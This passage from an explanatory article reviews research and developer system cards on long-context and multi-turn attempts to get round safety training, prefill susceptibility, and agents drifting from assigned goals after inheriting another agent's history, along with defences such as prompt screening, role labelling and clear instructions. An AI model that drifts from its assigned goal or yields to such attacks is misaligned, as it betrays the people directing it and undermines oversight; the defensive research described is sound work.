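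A shorter context window would prevent the problem, but it would also prevent every legitimate use of long prompts. Anthropic had more success with screening, in which a separate system classifies each prompt and, if necessary, modifies it before it reaches the model. In one case, this cut the rate of harmful responses from 61% to 2%. Screening doesn't depend on whether safety training changed the model's prior or its knowledge, but it can interfere with legitimate work. For example, a team that moderates online comments might well put hundreds of labelled abusive messages in a prompt, and a crude filter would block it.

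Chat systems mark which parts of a conversation came from the model, and providers could also reserve that mark for text the model really produced. When one agent takes over from another, the system could label the earlier work as somebody else's, or pass on a short factual record instead of the full transcript. These limits wouldn't stop a model from copying its own mistakes. In the test with changed instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking turned off kept following a goal from its own history.

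Clear instructions are the easiest defence to add for agents. Arike and colleagues found that telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal significantly reduced drift under pressure in all four models. When Menon and colleagues stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held, GPT-5-mini's adherence after a takeover went from imperfect to consistent, though most other models improved little. Menon and colleagues also recommend monitoring what builds up in an agent's context and running long simulations before release.

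The system cards that developers publish with new models now cover conversations of several turns, with mixed results. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on most measures of alignment but was slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6 to prefill, text that a developer supplies as the beginning of the model's answer and that the model may treat as its own speech. In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's behaviour over several turns as in line with Opus 4.8's, with fewer failed and borderline answers on a new test about elections. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports better results in conversations about biological weapons and worse results in those about surveillance and influence operations.

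OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also has a separate section on attempts to get round safety training over several turns. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the later GPT-6.2 models, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it found the models had become less resistant to such attempts and then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.

These results show that resistance doesn't improve steadily from one model to the next. But they compare new models with old ones, and don't show how one model's behaviour changes as the number of examples grows from ten to a thousand. A card could show this by plotting the rate of unwanted behaviour against context length, for the model before and after safety training.

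### Correction by example

Examples can also make a model behave better. Arike and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, the model that drifted most, continue work that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun. At every history length, it kept to its goal better than when it continued its own work. When Claude continued GPT-4o mini's work, it drifted in its purchases, which it had never done after its own work. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant, and Claude still did much better than GPT-4o mini after the swap, so a good history only partly makes up for a weaker model.

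An agent can benefit in the same way from copying its own early decisions. The four models drifted little under pressure alone when their instructions were clear, and Arike and colleagues suggest that the models stayed on course by repeating the pattern of their first responses. Copying became a problem when the goal changed. Training a model to ignore its history would therefore remove a source of stability as well as a source of drift. It would also make the model worse at learning from examples that a user wants it to follow.
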